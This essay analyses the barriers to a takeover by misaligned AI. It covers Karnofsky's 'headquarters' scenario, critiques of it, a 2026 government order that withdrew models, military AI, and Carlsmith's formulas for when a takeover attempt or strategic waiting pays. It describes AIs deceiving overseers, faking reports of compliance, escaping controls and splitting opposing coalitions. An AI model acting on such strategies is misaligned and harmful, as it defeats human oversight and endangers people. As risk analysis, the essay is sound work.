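The cases are still good evidence that a group can acquire an army within two years that it could never have raised at home, but weaker evidence that an AI could do the same. The Aztecs and Incas had no earlier experience of Europeans, whereas people have been discussing AI takeover for decades. An AI's potential allies could also ask another AI whether to believe its promises. They would have good reason to check, since the Spaniards later broke their treaties with the allies who had won the war for them.

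### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs would not need to be cleverer than humans to defeat them if there were enough AIs and they worked together. The argument relies on training a model needing far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so the hardware used for training could then run this many copies for a year:

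10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 320 million

This is over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If training took only 10²⁷ calculations, for example, the same hardware could run about 320,000 copies. But the copies could also earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research how to run more copies on the hardware they had.

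People could still switch off the data centres. Karnofsky therefore expects the AIs to look for a "headquarters", a property where they can run servers and build equipment without interference. They might get it in several ways:

- They could recruit people through deceit, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and have them rent land and servers in their own names.
- They could stay on their developer's computers and fake the evidence that they were doing their jobs.
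- They could make a deal with a government, or use military equipment that they already operated.

The AIs would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people planning a revolution often do. They would use the headquarters to make money, recruit more people and develop weapons. By the time others understood the danger, the headquarters might be able to do enough damage that governments would hesitate to attack it, as many small countries can today.

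Karnofsky doesn't think spreading AI among many companies and governments would prevent this, because the AIs might cooperate against all their owners. This is one of the argument's weakest points. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did cooperate, but they were copies taking the same test. AIs with different developers and different goals might have as much trouble agreeing as humans do, and an AI that betrayed a conspiracy might expect a reward from its owner.

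#### Two critiques

One critic argues that Karnofsky and others make it sound too easy for an AI to recruit human followers. Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers through their presence, speeches and success in battle, and it isn't clear that text or video could produce the same loyalty. If the AI used a human front man, it would depend on him to keep the followers loyal. Governments could freeze the money it used for bribes and blockade any territory it held. The critic also doubts that an AI would learn to manage large numbers of people just by getting good at solving problems, and points out that complex weapons take a long time to build, whoever designs them. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from design to full production.

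The point about front men is strong, since an AI that acts through a company director has the same weakness. The point about loyalty is less convincing, because users' protests over GPT-4o suggest that text alone can create a strong attachment, and Cortés's allies had reason to want the Aztecs gone whether or not they felt loyal to him.

Another critic accepts that a takeover is plausible but thinks Karnofsky leaves out geopolitics. The United States and China would see each other's progress towards human-level AI as a serious threat, and either might attack the other's data centres to stop that progress. The first to reach human-level AI might lead by only six months to two years. Governments would therefore want to put their best AI in fortified sites with their own power supply and an isolated, carefully chosen staff. These sites would be well suited to serve as a misaligned AI's headquarters,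 and it would not have to recruit anyone to build them.

This critic also doubts that anyone could use hundreds of millions of new workers at short notice. A manager who suddenly received a million staff would have to create jobs for them and decide who reported to whom. But the critic doesn't think Karnofsky's conclusion depends on such large numbers. If a government had already given an AI a fortified site and put it in charge of weapons, far fewer workers might be enough.

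Both critiques weaken the idea that an AI could secretly build power from nothing, but they do much less to rule out an AI that a government has made powerful for its own reasons.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026, the US government showed how much power it still had over AI. Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while only a few trusted organisations could use Mythos. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US government.

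The letter used export controls to ban all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It also covered foreign partners who were using the models to defend computer systems, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

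The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic argued that the method had revealed only minor software weaknesses, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several less capable models could find them too. The company trained a new filter that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable on July 1.

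In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the practical effect of the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic a global kill switch. The department can impose this kind of export control by letter, without the usual public consultation, though it had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it within hours.

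Anthropic had the chips, the weights, the money and the engineers, but the government made the final decision on whether customers could use the models. The government needed no soldiers or technical skill to enforce its order, because Anthropic's managers expected the courts and the police to support it, and the engineers did what the managers asked.

This is good evidence of the government's authority over a company, but much weaker evidence that the government could stop a misaligned AI. The order dealt with who could use the models. It did not require Anthropic to delete the weights and would not have affected a copy running secretly elsewhere. The models also did not try to resist. If an AI had been running Anthropic's data centres and had falsely reported that both models were off, the managers might have believed they had complied when the models were still running.

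The withdrawal was also easier because the models were three days old and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. A model that had run hospitals' schedules and companies' payrolls for five years would be much harder to withdraw. Even in this case, Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry.

The rules for using this power also remain unclear. The Center for American Progress argues that the controls turned a voluntary system of government testing into de facto licensing. The R Street Institute calls the order a form of mandatory approval that the president's executive order had ruled out earlier that month. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. A company that thinks an order is arbitrary has more reason to fight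 it in court, and the delay could be harmful if the danger were real.

### Human control of military force

People take such orders seriously ultimately because armed force backs them, and armed forces are using more AI. In July 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give about three million staff access to chatbots. Much of this use is office work and analysis, which gives an AI influence over what commanders read but no direct control of weapons.

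AI has also moved closer to decisions about whom to kill. In 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds checking each name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for comparing intelligence. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five 40-hour weeks.

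A takeover that depends on soldiers can fail if enough of them refuse orders, as the coups in Moscow and Seoul did. A drone that chooses and attacks its own targets removes that obstacle, whoever gives the orders. Suppliers can also refuse. According to the R Street Institute, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company before. The government could still look for a more willing supplier.

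The United States and China have begun to discuss limits on AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

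The scope of this agreement is unclear. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as referring to "any military decisions", while Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) describes an understanding about major military decisions. Udinmwen also notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

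"Involved" could also mean very little. An officer who has an hour, other sources of information and no fear of punishment can refuse to approve a strike. An officer with 20 seconds and only the AI's summary is also involved, but has almost no chance of noticing that the AI has chosen the wrong target. The other country would find it difficult to check the difference, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a human has approved its target.

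## Whether intelligence can make up for missing resources

Estimates of how long it takes to build a chip fab or win an ally come from watching people do these things. An AI much more intelligent than any person might find methods that nobody has thought of, as Canon did when it designed copiers that made Xerox's repair network less important. If the AI could find such a method for every resource it lacked, lacking them would hardly matter.

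### The case that intelligence is enough

The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement they helped write, argues that AI won't stop improving at human level. It gives the example of Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. It predicts that superintelligence will surpass humans by a wide margin in every capacity, including economic, scientific and military ones. If so, AI's present lack of money, factories and allies need not last, because getting them takes skill.

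Even computing power might matter less than it seems. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that their argument implies the amount of hardware would be "largely irrelevant" to an AI able to improve its own code. The reviewer complains that the book passes over this quickly.

In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky described how an AI might manage without factories. It would order custom proteins from online laboratories and pay someone to mix them, and the mixture would assemble itself into microscopic machines that could build more machines. Living cells show that something similar is physically possible. Some algae double in number in less than a day, using little more than sunlight, water and air.

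Evolution took billions of years to produce algae, and human engineers usually need many failed experiments to design anything new. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would need far less evidence than we do. In a 2008 story, he suggested that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. So the disagreement is partly about how much an AI could work out from data that people have already collected.

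AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, gives some support to both sides. Finding one protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years, and AlphaFold often predicts it in minutes. However, DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 shapes that researchers had found by experiment over several decades. Nobody has a similar collection of self-copying machines for an AI to learn from.

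People who think intelligence can make up for missing resources argue that they don't have to describe the AI's winning plan, since a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing a single move. This is a fair point, but we are confident about the grandmaster because strong players have beaten weak ones in countless games, and nobody has seen a superintelligence compete against a civilisation. The grandmaster also starts with as many pieces as the beginner, while an AI that lacks key resources would start at a disadvantage. And the claim that the AI "would find a way" is as empty as the circular claims about non-replicable resources unless someone can say what the AI could not do.

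### Handing over the keys

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) argues instead that an AI would not have to invent substitutes for our infrastructure, because "humans will hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". The piece is from a series in which individual writers give their own views.

In the essay's example, two investment firms use equally good AIs to trade shares. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows its AI blindly. Once the AIs are reliably better than human traders, the second firm makes far more trades and far more money. According to the essay, the same will happen elsewhere, so the most capable AI at any time will also be the one that controls the most.

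Withdrawing AI would then do harm. If a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it, removing the AI would mean 100 more deaths a week. People also find it hard to agree on even a brief shutdown. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, so President Hoover instead asked people to dim their lights for one minute.

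The investment example understates the risk of blindly trusting software. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes, and it soon sold itself to a rival. Firms that give software too much freedom may therefore fail before they can outcompete others. But this risk of failure does little to stop a misaligned AI that trades well for years to gain its owner's trust.

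MIRI also says it isn't clear what would happen if a US president ordered every AI company to shut down its systems. Anthropic's response to the June 2026 order is some evidence that a company would obey, at least while few customers depended on its models.

According to this argument, chip plants and power grids are hard to copy, but humans would not keep control of them. Such a loss of control is easier to believe in than Yudkowsky's microscopic machines, because companies and utilities are already delegating work to AI.

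### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both arguments give intelligence too large a role. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have far more power than people in the Stone Age did, though our brains are much the same, because we have better tools and knowledge.

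In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, greater capability first gives an AI more power, and that power then leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence usually think the first step can't be stopped, so they try to make sure a powerful AI would have good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining power at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the ordinary way organisations adopt technology to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Suppose a company tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it runs red lights and steals them. The company will switch it off and redesign it long before giving it anything important to do. This process should catch an AI that is clumsy or takes orders too literally. It would be less likely to catch one that behaved well until it had enough power, a problem that Narayanan and Kapoor regard as important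 but solvable by ordinary engineering.

#### People with AI tools

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we should compare AI with people who use AI, not with people working without it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, objects that this comparison makes the claim true by definition, because every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in humans.

The reply gives the history of chess as a warning. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. He then promoted "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team, and kept arguing that such teams beat computers playing alone. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013.

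Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but think it is unusual, because chess rewards very fast calculation and most real work doesn't. In slides for a talk on their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the computational limits that hold people back in chess from the lack of knowledge that holds them back in medical research. *AI is Not Normal Technology* answers that predicting protein shapes doesn't depend mainly on speed either, yet people stalled at about 40% accuracy and AlphaFold reached about 90%. Recent mathematical proofs are also evidence against the idea that AI surpasses humans only by calculating faster.

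Counting people and AI as one unit assumes that the AI is on the people's side, which would not be true in a takeover by misaligned AI. If a general's assistant is misaligned, its ability doesn't make the general any stronger and may weaken the general.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that some tests of persuasion only measure whether people believe something or will give up a £20 bonus, which leaves the prediction about persuasion mostly untested.

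#### One genius or a whole society

Katja Grace makes a related argument in AI Impacts' list of counterarguments. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he belongs to a society that has accumulated discoveries and whose members trade with each other. An AI as clever as Alice would need a similar connection to society, and people might not give it one.

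Being cleverer than the people around you doesn't seem to bring much power either. Grace cites estimates that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The extra money is useful, but it doesn't put them in charge.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years. Grace notes that it still took that long with the help of John von Neumann, a brilliant mathematician. The reason may be that most of the work was industrial production. More than four-fifths of the budget went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

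These are good reasons to doubt that one superhuman AI could quickly outdo civilisation. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that millions of copies working together could, because the copies would themselves form a society. Grace allows for this exception, and guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing human knowledge and at coordinating. A society of AIs would still need large industrial facilities, comparable to the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge.

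### What limits the returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a position between these views. Extra intelligence may help little when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei thinks we should ask how much extra intelligence helps with each task, and what else runs short once intelligence is plentiful.

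Amodei guesses at five limits:

- *The speed of the world.* Cells grow, metals cool and people answer messages at their own pace.
- *Data.* Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- *Complexity.* Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead, however clever they are.
- *People.* Laws, habits and governments slow many things down.
- *Physics.* Nothing travels faster than light.

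A misaligned AI would avoid some of the limits that people impose. Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would not break laws or hurt anyone to save time, but an AI without those scruples could skip safety checks as long as nobody caught it.

All five limits can look firmer than they are, because intelligence can change the method as well as speed up the thinking. Suppose a project needs C years of thinking and n experiments, one after another, that each take w years. If an AI thinks s times as fast as people do, the project takes:

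time = C/s + n × w

The figures below are invented. They start with a project that takes people ten years, and each row keeps the improvements from the row above.

| Improvement | Thinking | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 12 of 6 months each | 10 years |
| The AI thinks 100 times as fast | 2 weeks | 12 of 6 months each | 6 years |
| It chooses better experiments and needs fewer | 2 weeks | 4 of 6 months each | 2 years |
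| It invents a faster kind of experiment | 2 weeks | 4 of 2 weeks each | 10 weeks |

Speed alone saves less than half the time. Most of the saving comes from needing fewer experiments and finding a quicker way to do them. Amodei expects this to happen gradually, with many of the limits that constrain intelligence at first being overcome later. For example, researchers might learn to test in a dish what they now test in live animals. But inventing that method would also take experiments, which the table doesn't include.

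*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a widely held view that superintelligence would transform the world soon after it arrived, perhaps by fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. If everything sped up tenfold, a barrier that takes 20 years to overcome today would take two. But the speedup would probably be uneven, with software changing much faster than power stations.

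Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call the belief that superintelligence would remove every bottleneck "technological determinism". They link to Amodei's essay as an example, which is a little unfair given how much attention Amodei pays to bottlenecks. They expect the pace to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve.

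They also criticise people who identify a bottleneck without looking for ways around it. If drug trials take years, they ask whether computer simulations or better rules could shorten them. The same question is worth asking about every barrier to takeover, since people will be trying to remove many of these barriers for good reasons.

### Chess with missing pieces

Chess can be used to measure how much skill can make up for missing resources, because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces. In 2023 a blogger called titotal, a mediocre player, tried this against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Titotal beat Stockfish when it started without its queen, but found smaller handicaps much harder.

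Stockfish was not well suited to these games because it chooses moves as though its opponent will always find the best reply. A player who is a queen down does better to keep the position complicated and wait for mistakes. Volunteers working on another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, later trained versions of it to play with pieces missing. The version trained to play without a queen beats most amateurs in fast games, and the version trained to play without a knight has beaten grandmasters.

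Chess ratings show how much difference this kind of training can make. If one player is rated d points above the other, but starting without a piece costs them the equivalent of h points, their expected score (the share of points they win, with a draw counting as half) is roughly:

1 / (1 + 10^((h − d)/400))

Suppose a chess program is 2,000 Elo points better than its opponent but plays without a queen. If the missing queen lowers its effective rating by 2,400 points, it can expect to score about 9%. If practice without the queen reduces that loss to 1,600 points, it can expect to score about 91%. An AI might similarly learn to need less of some resource, so we shouldn't assume that the amount it needs today is fixed.

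Skill can't replace everything, however. A player with only a king can never checkmate anyone.

A real takeover would be easier than chess in some ways. An AI could hide its moves and intentions, whereas chess players can see the whole board and know from the first move that they have an opponent. Unlike chess pieces, people can also change sides, as many of the Aztecs' subjects did when they joined Cortés.

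In other ways, a takeover would be much harder than Leela's games. Leela could play as many practice games as its trainers liked and start again after every loss. An AI could not rehearse a takeover of the real world, and people might switch it off after one failed attempt. It would also face many opponents at once, some with strong AIs of their own.

### What AI had achieved by late 2026

Mathematics is close to a pure test of intelligence, because a proof needs no laboratory, factory or permit. By late 2026, AI had solved famous problems that had been open for decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. These results make it implausible that AI can only repeat what people already know.

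AI does worse when nobody can easily check the answer. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a clear test of success and its performance on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents produce research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. This work needed no laboratory either, so the agents' problem was judgement. Better models may well fix that, which makes it a different kind of problem from waiting for an experiment to finish.

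In materials science, prediction can be much faster than testing. In 2023, Google DeepMind published predictions of about 380,000 stable new materials. That same year, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley made 41 target materials in 17 days, though other chemists disputed whether any of them was new. At that rate, one such laboratory would need more than 400 years to make all 380,000. But 150 laboratories would need less than three years, so money could shorten the delay.

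Money helps less with developing medicines. Insilico Medicine used AI to design a drug for a fatal lung disease, and went from choosing a biological target to choosing a compound in about 18 months. It published the results of a trial in 71 patients in 2025, more than four years later, and still had to run larger trials. The patients took the drug for only 12 weeks, and most of the four years went on earlier safety tests, recruiting patients and getting approvals. A misaligned AI would skip some of these steps if it were developing something for its own use.

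ASML and TSMC still couldn't keep up with orders in October 2026, although they could presumably use AI models as good as anyone else's. The models may have helped, but not enough to end the shortage.

So AI's progress has been fastest where thinking was the only thing holding people back. This fits Amodei's account well. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose claim is about much more capable systems. Their view will become more plausible if AI begins to shorten the physical stages too, for instance by cutting the number of experiments a new drug needs.

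### Advantages that humans cannot copy

AI also has resources that no human can reproduce. We can judge how long these advantages would last as we would a firm's, by asking who else has them, what they depend on and how fast they decay.

#### Duplication

A hospital that wants 100 more surgeons has to find people who have each trained for ten years or more, whereas an AI only has to learn a skill once for every copy to have it. The years it takes to build expertise make a human organisation hard for human rivals to match, but they would offer little protection against an AI.

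People can't copy themselves, but companies and governments can run copies of their own AI. If they have the misaligned AI's weights, they can also copy it and watch how it behaves in thousands of invented situations. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest. If people catch one copy plotting, they have good reason to distrust all the others.

#### Speed

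Amodei expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. If a government took ten days to agree on a response to an attack, an AI working at 50 times human speed could meanwhile do 500 days' thinking to prepare for that response.

People will never think that fast, but they can use machines that do. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nuclear reactors, where automatic systems handle anything that requires superhuman reaction speed and people control the rest. Speed also does little for an AI that is waiting for a physical process. If a wafer spends three months in a fab, the AI would wait the equivalent of more than 12 years. Speed would help it most in a short conflict, such as a cyberattack or a coup, where the outcome may depend on a few hours of messages.

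#### Coordination

People in large organisations spend much of their time on meetings, contracts and supervision, partly because they want different things. Copies of one AI could share knowledge and perhaps goals, so they might need much less of this.

Copies of an AI might have different goals. Each copy has its own instructions and its own user, and most of OpenAI's agents stayed off the shared message board in July. Companies can make coordination harder by stopping copies from communicating, but that may not be enough, because identical copies in identical situations will often make the same choice anyway.

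Coordination may be the hardest of the three advantages for humans to match with their own AI systems. Well-behaved AIs would work for rival companies and governments, which would still have to agree on what to do. A misaligned AI whose copies all shared one goal could skip that step.

#### How quickly these advantages decay

All three advantages belong to AI in general, so a particular system has an edge over other AIs only while it is the most capable. At the current rate of progress, that lead may last only months. Human advantages such as chip plants, courts and alliances took much longer to build and usually last longer, unless people hand them over. A misaligned AI might therefore have to choose between acting while it is still the most capable system and waiting to gain more resources, by which time a newer AI might have replaced it.

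## What the barriers change in takeover scenarios

An AI that tries to seize power in a month faces different obstacles from one that takes ten years, and an AI that people have already put in charge of an army may face very few. In every case, though, it matters how the AI's chances of getting each lever combine and whether it would think the attempt worth making.

### Five levers at once

Suppose a takeover requires computing power, physical production, money, human allies and armed force. If an AI has a 50% chance of getting each of these, and the chances are independent, its chance of getting all five is:

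0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

This assumes that the AI has only one way to get each lever. If it can try three independent routes to each, and each route works half the time, its chance of getting any one lever is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Its chance of getting all five is then:

0.875⁵ ≈ 51%

These are illustrations, not forecasts. A long list of barriers tells us little until we know how many ways there are round each one.

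The chances would not really be independent, because one cause can affect several levers at once. If people discovered that an AI was plotting against them, its bank accounts, its allies and its access to data centres might all disappear in the same week. Suppose there is a 50% chance that people notice the plot early. If they do, each route has a 10% chance of working, and if they don't, each has a 90% chance. Any single route still works half the time on average, but the chance of getting all five levers changes:

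| | One route to each lever | Three routes to each lever |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 3% | 51% |
| Chances that depend on whether people notice | 30% | 50% |

With one route to each lever, the shared cause makes success about ten times as likely, because an AI that gets one lever will probably get the others too. Extra routes help the AI less than before, since they tend to fail together. With three routes, the AI's chance of success is about 0.15% if people notice early and more than 99% if they don't.

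### When an attempt is worth making

An AI with a 3% chance of success might decide not to try. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith sets out what would make an attempt rational. The AI must be able to make plans and carry them out, and it must care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. If it only cares about fetching a coffee in the next five minutes, a takeover that lasts a month is no help. Its decision then depends on five things:

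- *Satisfaction*: how good its best option is if it doesn't attempt a takeover.
- *Ambition*: how much it values the power it would have afterwards.
- *Inhibition*: how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- *Chance of success*.
- *Failure aversion*: how much it dislikes the outcome of trying and failing.

In a later essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she likes her job, how much she wants the money if she has to live that way, how she feels about stealing, and how much she fears prison.

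Let S be the value of a successful takeover, after subtracting anything the AI dislikes about the way it gets there. Let F be the value of failure and C the value of cooperating with humans. The attempt pays if its chance of success, p, satisfies:

p > (C − F) / (S − F)

If success is worth 1, failure 0 and cooperation 0.3, the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 30%. If failure is worth −1, the threshold rises to 65%. If the AI's inhibitions reduce the value of success to 0.6 and failure is again worth 0, the threshold is 50%.

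Barriers can deter an AI without making takeover impossible. They lower its chance of success and may also make success less attractive. Carlsmith points out that someone who would like to rule a flourishing kingdom might not want to conquer it if that required destroying it with nuclear weapons. Similarly, an AI would gain less from a war that wrecked the world's chip plants, because it would need years to replace them.

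Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk leaves out most of these considerations because it assumes that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. The risk of failure then hardly matters, the AI can choose a route that avoids its inhibitions, and even the slightest ambition is enough to motivate a takeover. In Bostrom's example, an AI that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. If takeover is difficult, we need to know much more about what the AI wants before we can predict what it will do.

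In a 2024 comment on Carlsmith's framework, Matthew Barnett emphasised the drawbacks of taking over by violence. A powerful AI might be better off trading and growing rich within the law. This option would raise C in the formula and make a takeover attempt less attractive, at least while the law still protected what the AI had earned.

#### Waiting

An AI that isn't ready to attempt a takeover may simply wait. Suppose it has a 40% chance now, and that this would rise to 60% in five years if people hadn't replaced it by then. Let q be the chance that it is still in place, and assume that being replaced is worth the same 0.3 as cooperating. Waiting is better than acting now if:

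0.6q + 0.3(1 − q) > 0.4

This is true if q exceeds 1/3. If being replaced is worth nothing to the AI, q must exceed 2/3.

An AI waiting to take over would behave much like one that had given up, so a long period without an attempt would be poor evidence that the barriers had worked.

### A sudden seizure by one system

In the fastest scenario, a company trains a model far more capable than any before it. The model escapes the company's controls, copies itself to other data centres, and disables communications and power supplies before governments understand what is happening.

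Nearly all the physical and social barriers constrain the AI in this case, because it has no time to get past them. It can't build a chip plant or earn an army's loyalty in two weeks. It would have to seize working data centres and power stations and keep their staff at work, but METR judged that the agents of early 2026 couldn't even withstand a serious investigation by their own developers. Unless the AI was already self-sufficient, it would also have to avoid doing so much damage that its own hardware stopped running.

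Legal barriers such as identity checks, property registers and bans on AI directors matter to an AI that plans to run a business for years, but they wouldn't affect a seizure of power, which would be over before anyone could get to court. The time it takes to build a chip plant also wouldn't matter until the AI's existing chips started to fail, and by then it might have people to build one for it.

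Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. But other companies' AIs would also be improving quickly, and slightly weaker AIs would already exist. People might have used these weaker AIs to strengthen computer security and to test the systems that monitor newer models. This protection depends on the weaker AIs being trustworthy, and a developer might not know whether they are.

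### The race against a coalition

An AI doesn't need to win in two weeks if it takes its opponents two years to respond. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* (2026) considers whether a company or government could use superintelligence to become an "AI hegemon", so powerful that no coalition of rivals could constrain it. The essay isn't about misaligned AI, but the same race would apply. An actor reaches "escape velocity" if:

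time to self-sustaining power < time for others to recognise the threat, coordinate and act

The left side depends on how much power the actor has and how fast that power is growing, and the right side depends on how readily its rivals would join forces and how strong they would be together.

Suppose an AI controls 1% of the world's economic and military power and needs 50% to take over, which requires about 5.6 doublings. Its opponents need two years to stop it: six months to recognise the threat, a year to form a coalition and six months to act. If the AI's power doubles every four months, it reaches 50% in about 23 months, just before its opponents can stop it. If its power doubles every six months, it needs almost three years and loses. A barrier that slows growth by a third could decide the outcome, even if the AI would eventually overcome it.

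#### Coalitions in history

The essay cites Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, which each expanded faster than their opponents could coordinate, then lost when their expansion slowed and their opponents had time to unite. The alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union shows that even bitter enemies can work together against a serious enough threat.

The details of this history are less encouraging. Other European powers recognised the threat from Napoleon early, but he defeated several coalitions they formed against him. Prussia and Austria even supplied troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812. They joined the coalition that overthrew him only in 1813, after he had lost most of his army in Russia.

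The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in 1939 and sold it grain and oil until the Germans invaded in June 1941. The United States sent supplies to Germany's enemies but joined the fighting only after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it. Hitler did much to unite his opponents. A careful AI would try to keep its own opponents from uniting, for example by offering each of them something they wanted.

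The Allies could respond late and still recover from early defeats because they had huge resources, including factories and oil fields, that their enemies had not captured and could not quickly match. Japan conquered much of South-East Asia in about six months, but the American economy was roughly five times the size of Japan's.

The essay's three examples are also all failures, whereas the state of Qin in ancient China succeeded against six rivals that had allied against it, on and off, for about a century. Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals, then conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC.

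A company can become a threat much faster than a country. The essay reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, doubling about every two months. It suggests that a price war started by Meta and cooperation among large AI companies on open-weight models may be the first attempts to form a coalition against Anthropic. But revenue is only one kind of power, and in June the US government could still make Anthropic withdraw its two best models within hours.

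### How long a technical lead lasts

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress was fairly gradual. He imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. In the faster future, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

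Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) (DSA means decisive strategic advantage). When everyone speeds up, a lead measured in years gets shorter. Suppose a project has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 ideas a year. The project is three years ahead. If the rivals start to discover 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put the project less than four months ahead.

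To keep its three-year lead, the project would need to be 3,000 ideas ahead. A 30-year lead would have required the same number at the old pace, so keeping a short lead in the fast period is about as hard as gaining a very long one in the slow period. It is harder still if most new ideas are public. Kokotajlo compares two projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway one after the other, with a strong wind pushing both. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the car in front gains little from its own engine.

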